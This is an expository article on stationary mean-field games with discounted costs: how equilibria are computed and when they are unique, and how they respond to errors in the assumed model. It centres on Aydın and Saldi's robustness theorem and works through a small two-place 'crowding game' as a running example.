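# Stationary mean-field games with discounted costs when the model is wrong

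## What is a mean-field game, and what is a stationary equilibrium?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of decision-makers, each of whom responds to the population as a whole rather than to particular individuals. A commuter, for example, cares how many cars will be on the bridge but not whose they are. The model treats the population as a continuum, so no single player affects the population distribution, meaning the share of players in each possible state. Each player's best strategy depends on this distribution, which in turn depends on what all the players do. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the distribution, and the players' strategies together produce that distribution.

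Some mean-field games run in discrete time, go on forever and discount future costs. Their natural solution is a stationary equilibrium, in which the share of players in each state stays constant from one period to the next, although individual players keep moving between states. Computing one requires a model of how states change, what states and actions cost, and how much players care about the future. Some of this model will be wrong. Aydın and Saldi (2023), in *Robustness and Approximation of Discrete-time Mean-field Games under Discounted Cost Criterion*, asked how such errors affect the equilibrium. Their theorem, the central result on the subject, shows that under certain conditions the computed equilibrium approaches the true equilibrium as the assumed law of motion approaches the true one.

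### Why a distribution is easier than a crowd

Economists usually model competition over time as a stochastic game, a framework Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In models of industries, each firm has a state, such as its product quality, and chooses an action each period. It then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its action and the other firms' states. The standard solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends on the current states of all firms and no firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

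Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, point to two problems with this concept when there are many players. The first is the size of a strategy. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) noted in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* that storing a single strategy for an industry of 20 firms with 40 possible states each would take more than 20 million gigabytes. This is because 20 interchangeable firms can be spread over 40 states in about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ ways, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes about 22 million gigabytes. The second problem is that it is hard to believe a firm tracks the exact state of hundreds of rivals.

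Both problems ease if the players' luck is independent. In a large industry, the firms' ups and downs then nearly cancel, so the number of firms at each quality level hardly changes, and a firm can do almost as well by knowing only its own state and the industry's long-run average. Weintraub and colleagues call such a strategy oblivious. It needs one entry for each of the firm's own states (40 numbers in the example above), however many rivals there are. But a recession that hits every firm does not average out, and neither do the fortunes of a dominant firm (their example is Microsoft in software). A mean-field game is the limiting case with a continuum of players, where the law of large numbers holds exactly.

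Equilibria can also be hard to compute for reasons other than size. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary matrix game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for these hardest problems. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the hardness extends to stationary Nash equilibria of stochastic games, because a matrix game is a stochastic game with one state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that a weaker solution concept is hard too. Even with only two players and discounting, it is PPAD-hard to approximate, to within a constant, a kind of stationary equilibrium in which the players may coordinate their actions. Moving to a continuum of players does not by itself remove the hardness, since one can rewrite any symmetric two-player matrix game as a game against a population. Extra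 structure in the costs and the law of motion helps when it makes the equilibrium unique and lets an analyst find it by iteration.

### Where the idea came from

Several groups arrived at the idea separately. In economics, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied "anonymous sequential games" in 1988 and proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate distribution evolves without randomness. *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 1989) extended the result to populations that face common shocks. *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) introduced the term "stationary equilibrium" in a model of a competitive industry in which firms enter, grow, shrink and leave.

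Hopenhayn's industry has infinitely many firms, each with a negligible market share, while data come from industries with finitely many. The oblivious strategies of Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) were meant to keep the convenience of the infinite model in a finite one. In *Industry Dynamics* (2010), the same economists showed that oblivious equilibria approach the stationary equilibria of the infinite model as the market grows, provided very large firms are rare enough. This condition can be checked only after computing the equilibrium. Adlakha and colleagues replaced it with conditions on the ingredients of the model. In their examples, these amount to decreasing returns, meaning that a firm must gain less from growing the bigger it already is.

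Engineering research on these games started from problems such as power control in wireless networks. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, observed that ordinary Nash strategies would require every agent to know the states and parameters of all the others. Their substitute, which they named the Nash certainty equivalence principle, has two steps. The first is to solve one agent's control problem, taking the population's effect as given. The second is to check that agents who behave this way produce the assumed effect. They took the second step from the physics of interacting particles, where a single typical particle can represent them all.

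The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions chose the name "mean-field game" by analogy with statistical mechanics. In *Mean field games* (2007), they worked through three examples from economics and finance, in which "rational players" with limited information respond to the aggregate result of everyone's actions. Both they and the engineers worked in continuous time, where an equilibrium is the solution of two coupled differential equations, one for the best control and one for the movement of the population.

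Discrete-time models came later and have a smaller literature. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) begins its history of them with Gomes and colleagues, who proved existence and uniqueness results for finite state spaces. In *Markov-Nash equilibria in mean-field games with discounted cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2018) proved that an equilibrium exists for discounted costs over an infinite horizon, with very general state spaces and a population that influences both costs and movements. Hopenhayn and Adlakha's group use "stationary equilibrium" for what Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, call a "mean field equilibrium". Economists also tend to maximise payoffs where control theorists minimise costs, but the two are equivalent after a change of sign.

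### The game and its two equilibrium conditions

In the formulation of Aydın and Saldi, a discrete-time mean-field game has these ingredients:

- a set X of states and a set A of actions;
- a transition law p(y | x, a, μ), the probability that a player in state x who takes action a moves to state y when the population distribution is μ;
- a cost c(x, a, μ), which the player pays each period;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the weight on next period's cost relative to this period's.

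The other players appear only through μ, a property economists call anonymity. For example, in one of the industry models of Adlakha and colleagues, a firm's revenue is proportional to its own attractiveness to customers divided by the average attractiveness of all firms, so its rivals affect its revenue only through that average.

A stationary policy π is a rule that picks an action from the current state alone, possibly at random, and never changes over time; π(a | x) is the probability of action a in state x. If the population distribution stays at μ, a player who follows π expects to pay the discounted cost

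J(π; μ) = E[ c(x₀, a₀, μ) + β c(x₁, a₁, μ) + β² c(x₂, a₂, μ) + … ],

where the starting state x₀ has distribution μ. With β = 0.9, a steady cost of 1 per period adds up to 10, and a cost ten periods away counts for about a third of its face value.

A stationary mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that satisfies two conditions. The policy must be optimal against the distribution:

J(π; μ) ≤ J(π′; μ) for every stationary policy π′.

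And the distribution must reproduce itself when everyone follows the policy:

μ(y) = Σₓ Σₐ p(y | x, a, μ) π(a | x) μ(x) for every state y.

With continuous states or actions, integrals take the place of the sums.

The optimality condition holds μ fixed while the player compares policies, because one player in a continuum cannot change μ. In the consistency condition, μ appears on both sides and also inside p, so the equation is generally not linear in μ. Adlakha and colleagues make the slightly stronger requirement that the policy be optimal from every starting state. The two versions differ only in states that contain none of the population.

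Stationarity is a restriction because if a population starts away from μ, its distribution changes over time, and players who look ahead will want policies that change with it. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025) explain in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria...* that solving this general case exactly means solving infinitely many equations at once, since the best policy today depends on all future distributions and today's distribution depends on all past policies. Finding a stationary equilibrium requires solving only the two equations above. A stationary equilibrium also solves the general problem when the population starts at μ, because a population that starts there and follows π stays there.

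### A running example: the crowding game

The following game is a toy, constructed for illustration, and small enough to solve by hand. There are two places, a quiet one (x = 0) and a crowded one (x = 1). Each period a player chooses an effort a between 0 and 1 and then lands in the crowded place next period with probability θ(1 − a). So θ is the chance of ending up in the crowd without trying to avoid it, and full effort avoids it for certain. Let m be the share of players in the crowded place. The cost per period is

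λ·m·x + a²/2.

A player in the quiet place pays only for effort. A player in the crowded place also pays λm, which grows with the crowd.

To find the best effort, hold m fixed and write down the Q-function, the total discounted cost of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Where a player stands today has no bearing on where that player lands tomorrow. Starting a period in the crowded place is therefore worse than starting it in the quiet place by exactly λm, this period's crowding cost, and by nothing more. If V(0) is the optimal cost from the quiet place, then

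Q(x, a) = λmx + a²/2 + β[V(0) + θ(1 − a)λm].

An extra unit of effort costs a at the margin and saves βθλm. Setting the two equal gives the best effort,

a = βθλm,

as long as this does not exceed 1. It is the same in both places. If everybody makes this effort, the share in the crowded place next period is θ(1 − a), and consistency requires that this equal m:

m = θ(1 − βθλm), and so m = θ/(1 + βλθ²).

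With β = 0.9, λ = 1 and θ = 0.8, the equilibrium has m ≈ 0.508 and a ≈ 0.365. About half the population is in the crowded place at any time, but the individuals there change, because each player has a 51% chance of being there next period wherever they are now. The average cost is about 0.324 per period, or 3.24 in total after discounting.

The crowd that players expect matches the crowd they create only when everyone's effort is 0.508. If nobody made any effort, 80% of players would be in the crowded place, and the best effort against a crowd of that size would be 0.576. If everyone switched to 0.576, the share would drop to 33.9%, and the best effort would then be 0.244.

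### Distances, contraction and strong convexity

To tell whether a small error in the model has a small effect, we need to measure both, and there is more than one way to measure the distance between probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, though some authors use twice that number. In the crowding game, where the two places are one unit apart, the two measures agree, so shares of 0.5 and 0.6 in the crowded place are 0.1 apart by either one. On a continuous line, they can differ greatly. If one distribution has all its mass at 0 and the other has all its mass at 0.01, W₁ is 0.01 but total variation is 1, its maximum.

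A forecast that is slightly off everywhere thus counts as nearly right under W₁ and as completely wrong under total variation. Aydın and Saldi use W₁ to compare transition laws, so on a bounded state space their theorem covers errors that a theorem stated in total variation would not. They also write W₁ equivalently as the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. This form connects distributions to costs. If a cost changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and two distributions are 0.1 apart in W₁, the expected costs differ by at most 0.3.

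A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. In the crowding game, if everyone chooses their best effort in response to a guess m about the crowd, the resulting crowd is 0.8 − 0.576m. Two guesses that are 0.1 apart lead to crowds 0.0576 apart, so the map from guess to crowd is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Here that point is the equilibrium share 0.508. Aydın and Saldi's general proof works the same way, except that their map acts on a Q-function and a distribution together.

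Such a map shrinks distances only if players don't overreact, and strong convexity limits how much they react. A cost is strongly convex in the action, with constant ρ, if it remains convex after subtracting ρa²/2. Its curvature is then at least ρ everywhere, so the best action is unique, and a change of δ in the slope of the cost moves that action by at most δ/ρ. The effort cost a²/2 has ρ = 1. When m rises by 0.1, the marginal saving from effort rises by 0.072, and so does the best effort. With an effort cost of 2a², where ρ = 4, the best effort would rise by only 0.018.

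If the cost of effort were linear, 0.36a, instead of curved, the best effort would be 0 for every m below 0.5 and 1 for every m above it. A tiny change in the expected crowd could then switch the whole population's effort between 0 and 1.

### How a model can be wrong

The true model consists of the actual transition law, cost and discount factor, and the assumed model consists of those used in the computation. The two models can differ in any of these three parts. In the crowding game, the assumed transition law has an error in θ if players drift into the crowded place more often than the analyst estimated from the data. The assumed cost has an error in λ if crowding bothers players more than the analyst thought. The assumed discount factor β is wrong if players are more or less patient than assumed.

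Even in this small game, errors in different parameters have different effects. The parameters β and λ enter the equilibrium only as the product βλ, so someone who observed only the equilibrium could not tell whether players were impatient or did not much mind a crowd. A higher θ directly pushes people into the crowded place, but it also makes effort more worthwhile, which has the opposite effect.

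The literature has also treated the transition law, the cost and the discount factor β unevenly. Aydın and Saldi let only the transition law vary and keep the discount factor fixed, though they remark that a similar analysis works for costs that converge to the true cost in a suitable sense. The closest work on β is by Light and Weintraub, who study which way an equilibrium shifts when the discount factor or the cost of investment changes. They consider a parameter that actually changes, for example through a new policy, but the same comparison of two equilibria applies when the analyst has the parameter wrong.

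Model error raises two questions that call for different mathematics. One is about the equilibrium itself. If players trust the assumed model, how much does the equilibrium computed from it differ from the true model's equilibrium, and is the difference small when the error is small?

The other question is how players should act if they know they may be wrong. In *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026), each player plans against the worst transition law in an uncertainty set, which contains the laws that the player considers possible. The paper proves that a stationary equilibrium exists when all players plan this way. Their caution changes their behaviour, so it changes the equilibrium even when the assumed model is right. In the crowding game, a player who thinks θ could be as high as 0.9 will make more effort than one who is sure it is 0.8. If the true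 value is 0.8 and everyone makes this extra effort, the crowded place empties somewhat, which removes part of the reason for the effort.

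## How is the equilibrium computed, and when is there only one?

A decision-maker who knows the model and faces no other players can find the best policy by value iteration, a standard method that starts from a guess at the Q-function and repeatedly improves it by looking one period ahead. In a mean-field game, costs and movements also depend on the population distribution, so the method has to find that distribution as well. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019), in *Value Iteration Algorithm for Mean-field Games*, update guesses at the Q-function and the distribution in every round. Earlier work on discrete-time mean-field games had mostly proved that an equilibrium exists, without giving a way to compute it.

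### One round of value iteration

A round begins with a guess Q at the Q-function and a guess μ at the distribution. It has three steps:

1. Update the Q-function. Holding μ fixed, the new value of action a in state x is this period's cost plus β times the expected cost from the next state onwards, taken from the old Q.
2. Take the minimising action. In each state x, this is the action f(x) with the lowest new value.
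3. Push the population one step forward. The new μ is the distribution that results if everyone takes the action f(x) for one period.

Aydın and Saldi write the round as an operator with two components, one for the Q-function and one for the distribution:

H₁(Q, μ)(x, a) = c(x, a, μ) + β Σ_y Q_min(y) p(y | x, a, μ)

H₂(Q, μ)(y) = Σₓ p(y | x, f(x), μ) μ(x)

Here Q_min(y) is the lowest value of Q(y, b) over all actions b. If a round changes neither Q nor μ, then f and μ form a stationary equilibrium.

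Take the crowding game with β = 0.9, λ = 1 and θ = 0.8, and start with Q = 0 everywhere and 80% of players in the crowded place. In the first round, a Q-function of zero gives players no reason to avoid the crowd, so nobody makes an effort and the share stays at 0.8. The updated Q-function does include the cost of crowding. In the second round players therefore make an effort of 0.576, and the share falls to 0.339. Continuing in this way gives the shares

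0.8, 0.8, 0.339, 0.339, 0.605, 0.605, 0.452, 0.452, …

which approach the equilibrium share of 0.508. Each number appears twice because a change in the crowd takes one round to reach the Q-function and another to reach people's effort. Every two rounds, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by the factor βλθ² = 0.576 and changes sign.

A slower algorithm solves the single-player problem completely for each guess at the distribution before it moves the population. In the crowding game it would give the same shares without the repeats, but in most games each of its steps takes many updates of Q. Aydın and Saldi proved that the faster algorithm converges under the same conditions that earlier work needed for the slower one.

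### A condition for convergence

Their proof takes two different guesses, (Q, μ) and (Q̃, μ̃), and bounds how far apart they can still be after one round. The bounds depend on how sensitive the parts of the model are to one another:

- L₁ limits how fast the cost changes with the population distribution, and L₂ how fast it changes with the player's own state.
- K₁ limits how far the distribution of the next state moves, in W₁, per unit of change in the action or the population distribution. K₂ does the same for the player's own state or the action.
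- ρ is the strong convexity constant of H₁(Q, μ)(x, ·), the function that the player minimises when choosing an action.
- K_F limits how fast the slope of that function changes with the state, the Q-function and the distribution.

A further constant, α, matters only when costs are unbounded. For bounded costs one can take α = 1. The two bounds are

‖H₁(Q, μ) − H₁(Q̃, μ̃)‖ ≤ αβ ‖Q − Q̃‖ + (L₁ + βK₁L₂/(1 − βK₂)) W₁(μ, μ̃)

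W₁(H₂(Q, μ), H₂(Q̃, μ̃)) ≤ (K_F K₁/ρ) ‖Q − Q̃‖ + (1 + K_F/ρ)(K₁ + K₂) W₁(μ, μ̃).

In the first bound, discounting shrinks any error in Q. An error in μ affects this period's cost, which accounts for L₁, and the next state. The fraction L₂/(1 − βK₂) is the most that the optimal cost can change per unit of distance between two starting states. It is the sum of a geometric series, with a difference of L₂ in the first period, at most βK₂L₂ in the second, and so on. In the second bound, the ratio K_F/ρ limits how far the chosen action can move, which requires strong convexity.

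Theorem 1 of Aydın and Saldi combines these coefficients into three numbers:

k = max(αβ, (1 + K_F/ρ)(K₁ + K₂))

k₁ = K_F K₁ / (ρ(1 − αβ))

k₂ = (1 − (1 + K_F/ρ)(K₁ + K₂)) / (L₁ + βK₁L₂/(1 − βK₂))

The first constant, k, measures persistence, as the larger of the fraction of an error in Q that can remain in Q after a round and the corresponding fraction for μ. The other two compare persistence with spillover, the effect of an error in Q on μ or the reverse. The constant k₁ is small when errors in Q have little effect on the distribution μ or fade quickly, and k₂ is large when errors in μ fade quickly or have little effect on Q. If k < 1 and k₁ < k₂, the operator has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. The condition k₁ < k₂ means that the product of the two spillovers is smaller than the product of the fractions of a Q-error and a μ-error that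 disappear each round.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi needed the stronger condition k₁ < 1 < k₂. Errors in Q are in units of cost and errors in μ are in units of distance, so adding them requires a conversion factor, and the original proof in effect used 1. Aydın and Saldi multiply all costs by a constant γ, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged, just as switching from dollars to cents would. The operator for the rescaled game is a contraction whenever k₁ < γ < k₂, so it is enough that k₁ < k₂. The costs don't have to be rescaled in practice, because if the iteration converges for one γ, it converges for all of them, including γ = 1.

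In the crowding game with β = 0.9, λ = 1 and θ = 0.1, k₁ is 0.18 and k₂ is about 0.70. The older condition fails because k₂ is below 1, but the newer one holds.

### A game that fails the condition

With θ = 0.8, the theorem no longer applies. One extra unit of effort changes the chance of landing in the crowded place by 0.8. K₁ and K₂ both cover changes in the action, so each is at least 0.8. Their sum is therefore at least 1.6, which makes k greater than 1 whatever the other constants are. Here k is about 3.9, because K_F = 2βθ = 1.44. The iteration still converges, as the sequence of shares above showed.

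The bound is loose here because it must also hold for games where a player's location today affects their location tomorrow. In the crowding game it doesn't, so an error in μ has no direct effect on the next μ, but the bound still allows the error to grow by a factor of 3.9. With β = 0.9 and λ = 1, the theorem covers the crowding game only for θ up to about 0.16. A modeller whose game fails the condition therefore learns very little about whether value iteration will work.

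Uniqueness does not depend on the iteration converging. Suppose players mind the crowd twice as much, so λ = 2 and βλθ² = 1.152. The equilibrium share is 0.8/2.152 ≈ 0.372, with an effort of about 0.535. This equilibrium is the only one because a larger expected crowd never reduces effort, and so never increases the actual crowd. The expected and actual crowds can therefore be equal at only one value.

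But if everyone repeatedly chooses the best response to the last crowd, the population never gets there. Against a crowd of 0.8, the best effort reaches its maximum of 1, so the crowded place empties completely. Against an empty crowded place, the best effort is 0, and the share returns to 0.8. From any starting point except the equilibrium itself, the share ends up alternating between 0 and 0.8. (Value iteration, with its one-round delay, spends two rounds at each.)

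Averaging cures this. If each new guess is halfway between the old guess and the crowd it leads to, the shares from a start of 0.8 are

0.8, 0.4, 0.370, 0.372, …

and the iteration is as good as finished after three steps. Overshooting by a factor of 1.152 becomes a change of (1 − 1.152)/2 = −0.076 times the old error. An even split is not essential, and any weight on the new crowd below about 0.93 makes the averaged map a contraction. An older method called fictitious play is based on a similar idea, with players responding to the average of all past distributions. Anahtarci and colleagues note that its convergence proof for finite-state games with a finite horizon uses a monotonicity condition, which they call "quite restrictive".

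### Uniqueness from the direction of the response

The best-known condition of this kind is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Suppose that the population enters a player's cost only through a separate term f(x, μ) and does not affect movements. The condition is

Σₓ (f(x, μ) − f(x, ν)) (μ(x) − ν(x)) ≥ 0 for all distributions μ and ν.

Monotonicity roughly means that places get more costly as they fill up. In the crowding game, the sum is λ(m − m′)², where m and m′ are the crowded shares under the two distributions. It is never negative, however large λ is. Contraction conditions limit the size of players' responses, while monotonicity concerns only their direction.

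The usual proof of uniqueness compares two equilibria, (π, μ) and (π′, μ′). Players in each do at least as well with their own policy as they would with the other one. If both populations start from the same distribution, adding these two inequalities shows that the sum above is at most zero for the two equilibria, which strict monotonicity rules out unless they coincide. Stationary equilibria with discounting are harder, because the two populations start from different distributions. A player in the first population who copied the second would need time to become distributed like it, and discounting gives that transition period weight. What one can prove is

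Σₓ (f(x, μ) − f(x, μ′)) (μ(x) − μ′(x)) ≤ (1 − β) Σₓ (V(x) − V′(x)) (μ(x) − μ′(x)),

where V and V′ are the optimal costs in the two equilibria. The right-hand side can be positive, so monotonicity alone doesn't finish the proof, though the extra term matters less as players become more patient. Aydın and Saldi likewise remark that the discrete-time version of monotonicity needs further conditions. In the crowding game the missing piece is easy to supply. Being in the crowded place costs λm more than being in the quiet one, so the inequality becomes λ(m − m′)² ≤ (1 − β)λ(m − m′)². With λ and β positive, this is possible only if m = m′.

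Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, describe contraction and monotonicity as the two main settings for computing equilibria. Monotone games have workable algorithms for any horizon and any degree of sensitivity, whereas contraction arguments mostly need the sensitivities to be small. Some models allow both approaches. For example, *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (2026), which studies players who interact through a network, proves uniqueness both ways.

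Many economic models are not monotone in the Lasry–Lions sense, including those that Light and Weintraub study. Their theorem uses an ordering of states from low to high, such as a firm's production capacity, and looks at how players move between states when they behave optimally. It requires the following:

- A player in a higher state today is more likely to be in a high state tomorrow.
- When the rest of the population is in higher states, a player is less likely to be in a high state tomorrow.
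- For any fixed population, a player's long-run distribution is the same from every starting state.
- The optimal action is unique.
- Any two populations can be ranked as higher or lower, in a way that agrees with the ordering of states.

Then there is at most one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and call the one with the higher population H and the other L. If a player in H and a player in L start from the same distribution, the player in H is less likely to move up because the population there is higher. After every period, the distribution of the player in L is therefore at least as high as that of the player in H. In the long run, each player's distribution becomes the population distribution, so the population in L is at least as high as the one in H. Since H was chosen as the higher, the two must rank equally. Players then face the same incentives in both equilibria, so they behave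 in the same way and end up with the same distribution.

In an industry, the second requirement typically holds because a firm gains less from investing in capacity when its rivals already have a lot of it. The crowding game meets all five requirements. The populations can be ranked by the single number m, and a higher m raises effort, which lowers everyone's chance of being in the crowded place. The first requirement holds even though today's location has no effect on tomorrow's, because the theorem does not need a strict increase. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every positive λ, including λ = 2, where best responses cycle, but the theorem does not provide an algorithm for finding it.

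The main limitation of this uniqueness result is that it requires a way to rank populations. Ranking is easy if a population affects players only through one number, such as total capacity. If one number matters for profits and another for movements, one population may be higher on the first and lower on the second. Light and Weintraub show that several equilibria are then possible, but that no equilibrium can be higher than another on both. The result also places requirements on optimal behaviour, which the modeller doesn't know in advance. For standard models of competition and of household saving, Light and Weintraub derive these requirements from assumptions about costs and technology. They want uniqueness because, with several equilibria, the predicted effect of a policy depends on which one the analyst happens to compute.

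### Smoothing the best response

Some games have neither small sensitivities nor a helpful direction of response. *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) cites a proof that computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete when costs and transitions are known only to vary gradually. A common approach for such games is to change the game slightly.

When players choose from a finite list of actions, the expected cost is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so the best response can jump. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, add a strongly convex function of these probabilities to the cost. (They work with rewards, so they subtract it.) The typical choice is negative entropy, Σₐ π(a | x) ln π(a | x), times a weight ρ. This penalizes concentrating on a single action, so players mix. The probability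 of an action becomes proportional to exp(−Q(x, a)/ρ), where Q is the action's cost before the entropy term. If no action's Q-value changes by more than δ, the probabilities change by at most δ/ρ in total. The model itself no longer has to be convex.

The crowding game has this problem if effort is all or nothing, at a cost of 0.36 (with β = 0.9, λ = 1 and θ = 0.8). In equilibrium exactly half the population is in the crowded place and players are indifferent, with 37.5% of them making the effort. Iterating best responses cannot find this, because the share alternates between 0 and 0.8. With an entropy term, the probability of making the effort is

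1/(1 + exp((0.36 − 0.72m)/ρ)).

For ρ = 0.2 the iteration converges, but to m ≈ 0.442 instead of the true equilibrium, 0.5. Lowering ρ to 0.05 moves the smoothed game's equilibrium closer, to 0.474, but responses near it are then so steep that the iteration no longer converges. In this example any ρ above 0.144 guarantees convergence, so removing most of the bias means giving up that guarantee.

This bias affects what happens when the model is wrong. Anahtarci and colleagues count robustness among the advantages of regularisation, because a small error can't make a gradual best response jump. Aydın and Saldi warn that the regularised policy deviates from the original one, and that when the model is also wrong this deviation "can become uncontrollable". Their theorem avoids the bias by assuming that the original problem is strongly convex. Both positions are reasonable, and which matters more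 depends on the game. The all-or-nothing version of the crowding game isn't strongly convex, so Aydın and Saldi's theorem doesn't cover it.

Regularisation does not guarantee a contraction either. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...*, give conditions for several populations that affect one another. For one population, their condition for a stationary equilibrium simplifies to

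(3/2) K (1 + L̄/(ρ(1 − β))) < 1, where L̄ = L/(1 − βK/2).

Here L and K bound how fast the cost and the movements change with the state, the action and the population. Less smoothing and more patience both make the condition harder to meet. With β = 0.9, the term L̄/ρ is multiplied by ten. The condition also requires K to be below 2/3, however much one smooths. In the all-or-nothing game K is 0.8, so the condition fails for every ρ, even where the iteration clearly converges.

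### What the 2026 results add

Aydın and Başar show that changing the order of updates does not relax such conditions as long as one uses only the sensitivities of the model. Letting some populations adjust faster than others leaves the condition unchanged. For games with a finite horizon, they also show that updating Q-functions and distributions together works under the same condition as solving for the Q-functions first.

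They do find that the finite-horizon condition is weaker than the stationary one. It has the form

(K̄ + L̄K/ρ)/r + βL̄K/(ρ(1 − βr)) < 1,

where K̄ is another combination of the same constants, and it is enough that the inequality holds for some suitable r. Setting r = 1 gives back the stationary condition. Choosing a different r amounts to weighting errors differently at different dates, which a stationary problem leaves no room for.

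Aydın, Başar and Saldi use this slack to approximate stationary equilibria. They solve a long finite-horizon game and look for a final Q-function that one more backward step leaves unchanged. Under additional assumptions, the solutions approach a stationary equilibrium as the horizon grows. The method needs a small discount factor, but it works even when there are several stationary equilibria. Aydın and colleagues give an example in which it converges and earlier algorithms do not.

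Impatience also helps in the crowding game with λ = 2, where best responses stop cycling once β falls below 0.78 because players care less about where they will be next period. Continelli, De Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *On Monotonicity in Mean Field Games Induced by Discount Factor Transformations*, explain a similar effect in continuous time. Earlier work had shown that strong enough discounting makes the equilibrium unique even without monotonicity, but not quite why. Continelli and colleagues use a change of variables to remove the discount factor from the game, and show that discounting reappears as displacement monotonicity. This condition is related to the Lasry–Lions condition, but it compares two populations by how far players would have to move instead of by how many are in each place.

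Their result comes with an explicit threshold. Let r now be the discount rate, so that a cost at time t has weight e^(−rt), let 1/δ scale the cost of control, and let C measure how badly the crowd's effect on costs violates displacement monotonicity. When the cost of control is quadratic, the equilibrium is unique if

r²/(4δ) ≥ C.

Doubling the discount rate thus quadruples the allowed violation. But this guarantees uniqueness only from a given starting distribution, so a game could still have two stationary equilibria, one for each of two starting distributions. Continelli and colleagues prove uniqueness of stationary equilibria in the quadratic case under the stronger assumption that the crowd's effect is itself strongly displacement monotone. Strong discounting also helps with computation in continuous time, where contraction conditions usually get stricter as the horizon gets longer.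 Yan and colleagues show that a large enough discount rate, together with entropy regularisation, gives a condition that does not depend on the horizon.

A different approach works for potential games, in which the crowd's effect on each player's cost is the derivative of a single function of the whole distribution, called the potential. *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (Höfer, 2026) studies such games in continuous time with discounting, for players who move with random noise on a circle or a higher-dimensional torus. The stationary equilibria are exactly the critical points of a "free energy", the sum of the potential and two terms that penalise concentration.

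The crowding game has an energy of this kind as well. Holding the share at m takes an effort of a = 1 − m/θ, and the equilibrium is the point where

a²/2 + βλm²/2

has zero slope in m. For positive λ this function is bowl-shaped, so there is only one such point. If players were drawn to crowds, λ would be negative, and a sufficiently negative λ would turn the bowl upside down.

Höfer's criterion for uniqueness applies even when the potential is not convex. If the population at a stationary equilibrium were left to spread by pure diffusion, as heat does, the potential would have to rise initially at least as fast as a constant times a certain measure of how uneven the distribution is. The constant grows with the noise and the discount rate. If no uneven distribution satisfies this condition, the uniform distribution is the only candidate for a stationary equilibrium. Höfer applies this to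 a game based on the Kuramoto model of synchronisation, in which players try to align their phases. When the penalty for misalignment is small enough, the only stationary equilibrium has phases spread evenly around the circle, and every other equilibrium of the game converges to it over time from any starting distribution.

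## Does a small model error leave the equilibrium nearly unchanged?

In the crowding game, θ is the chance of landing in the crowded place without making any effort. Suppose β = 0.9, λ = 1 and the true value of θ is 0.8, but an analyst takes it to be 0.7. The formula m = θ/(1 + βλθ²) then gives a predicted crowd of 0.486, while the true equilibrium has 0.508. The predicted effort is further off, at 0.306 instead of 0.365. A better estimate of θ = 0.79 brings both predictions closer, with a crowd of 0.506 and effort of 0.360.

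The formula shows that this equilibrium changes gradually with θ, but most games have no formula. Aydın and Saldi prove the same for a much larger class of games. Their limit result guarantees that a sufficiently accurate model gives an equilibrium within any tolerance the analyst chooses, but it doesn't specify how accurate the model must be, so this analyst can't use it to determine whether 0.7 is good enough.

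Kara and Yüksel (2018) studied the earlier problem of a single decision-maker in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*. They ask whether the optimal cost computed from the wrong model approaches the true optimal cost as the model improves, and, separately, whether a policy designed for the wrong model does almost as well in the true model as the best policy. In a mean-field game, an error in the policy also changes the population, which affects everyone's costs and movements. A proof therefore has to follow the Q-function, the policy and the distribution together.

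### When does one model approach another?

The simplest way to compare two transition laws is to fix the state and the action and measure the distance between the two distributions of the next state. Kara and Yüksel consider several distances, and the choice among them determines which errors count as small.

For a system without randomness, a slightly wrong law of motion is never close to the true one in total variation. Weak convergence requires only that the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges, and on a bounded state space it is equivalent to convergence in W₁. It is also better suited to models estimated from data. A distribution estimated by counting observations has all its mass on finitely many points, so it never approaches a smooth density in total variation, though it typically converges weakly as observations accumulate.

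Weak convergence covers more model errors than total variation, but it makes robustness harder to prove. Kara and Yüksel show that the optimal cost depends continuously on the model under total variation, given mild extra assumptions. Under weak convergence they need further restrictions, and they give counterexamples in which continuity fails under weak convergence alone.

Comparing the laws one action at a time can also miss an error, as a modified crowding game shows. Let the true θ be 0.8, and let the nth assumed model be wrong only for efforts below 2/n. In that model, the chance of landing in the crowded place falls from 0.8 at zero effort to 0 at an effort of 1/n, then climbs back to its true value at 2/n. For any fixed effort, the error disappears once n is large enough. But players in each of these models choose an effort within the range where the model is wrong. With n = 10, they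 choose an effort of about 0.098, and the predicted crowd is 1.4%. As n grows, the predicted crowd tends to 0, while the true equilibrium crowd remains 50.8%.

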